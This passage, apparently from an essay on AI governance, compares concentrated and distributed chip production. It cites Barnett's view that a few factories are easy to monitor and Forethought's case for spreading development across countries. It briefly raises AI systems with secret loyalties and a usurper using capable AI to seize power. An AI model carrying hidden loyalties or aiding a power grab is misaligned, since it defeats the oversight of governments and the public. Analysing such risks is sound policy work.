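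Spreading control of AI and chip production across countries can also weaken outside pressure. Barnett sees concentrated chip production as an advantage because a few factories are easy to monitor. Forethought suggests supporting advanced AI development and the chip supply chain in several countries, so that more governments have a say in how AI develops. It warns that a single national project would make secret loyalties even harder for outsiders to find, and an international monopoly could have the same weakness. If many countries could make advanced chips, a usurper would be harder to cut off but would also face more rivals with capable AI.
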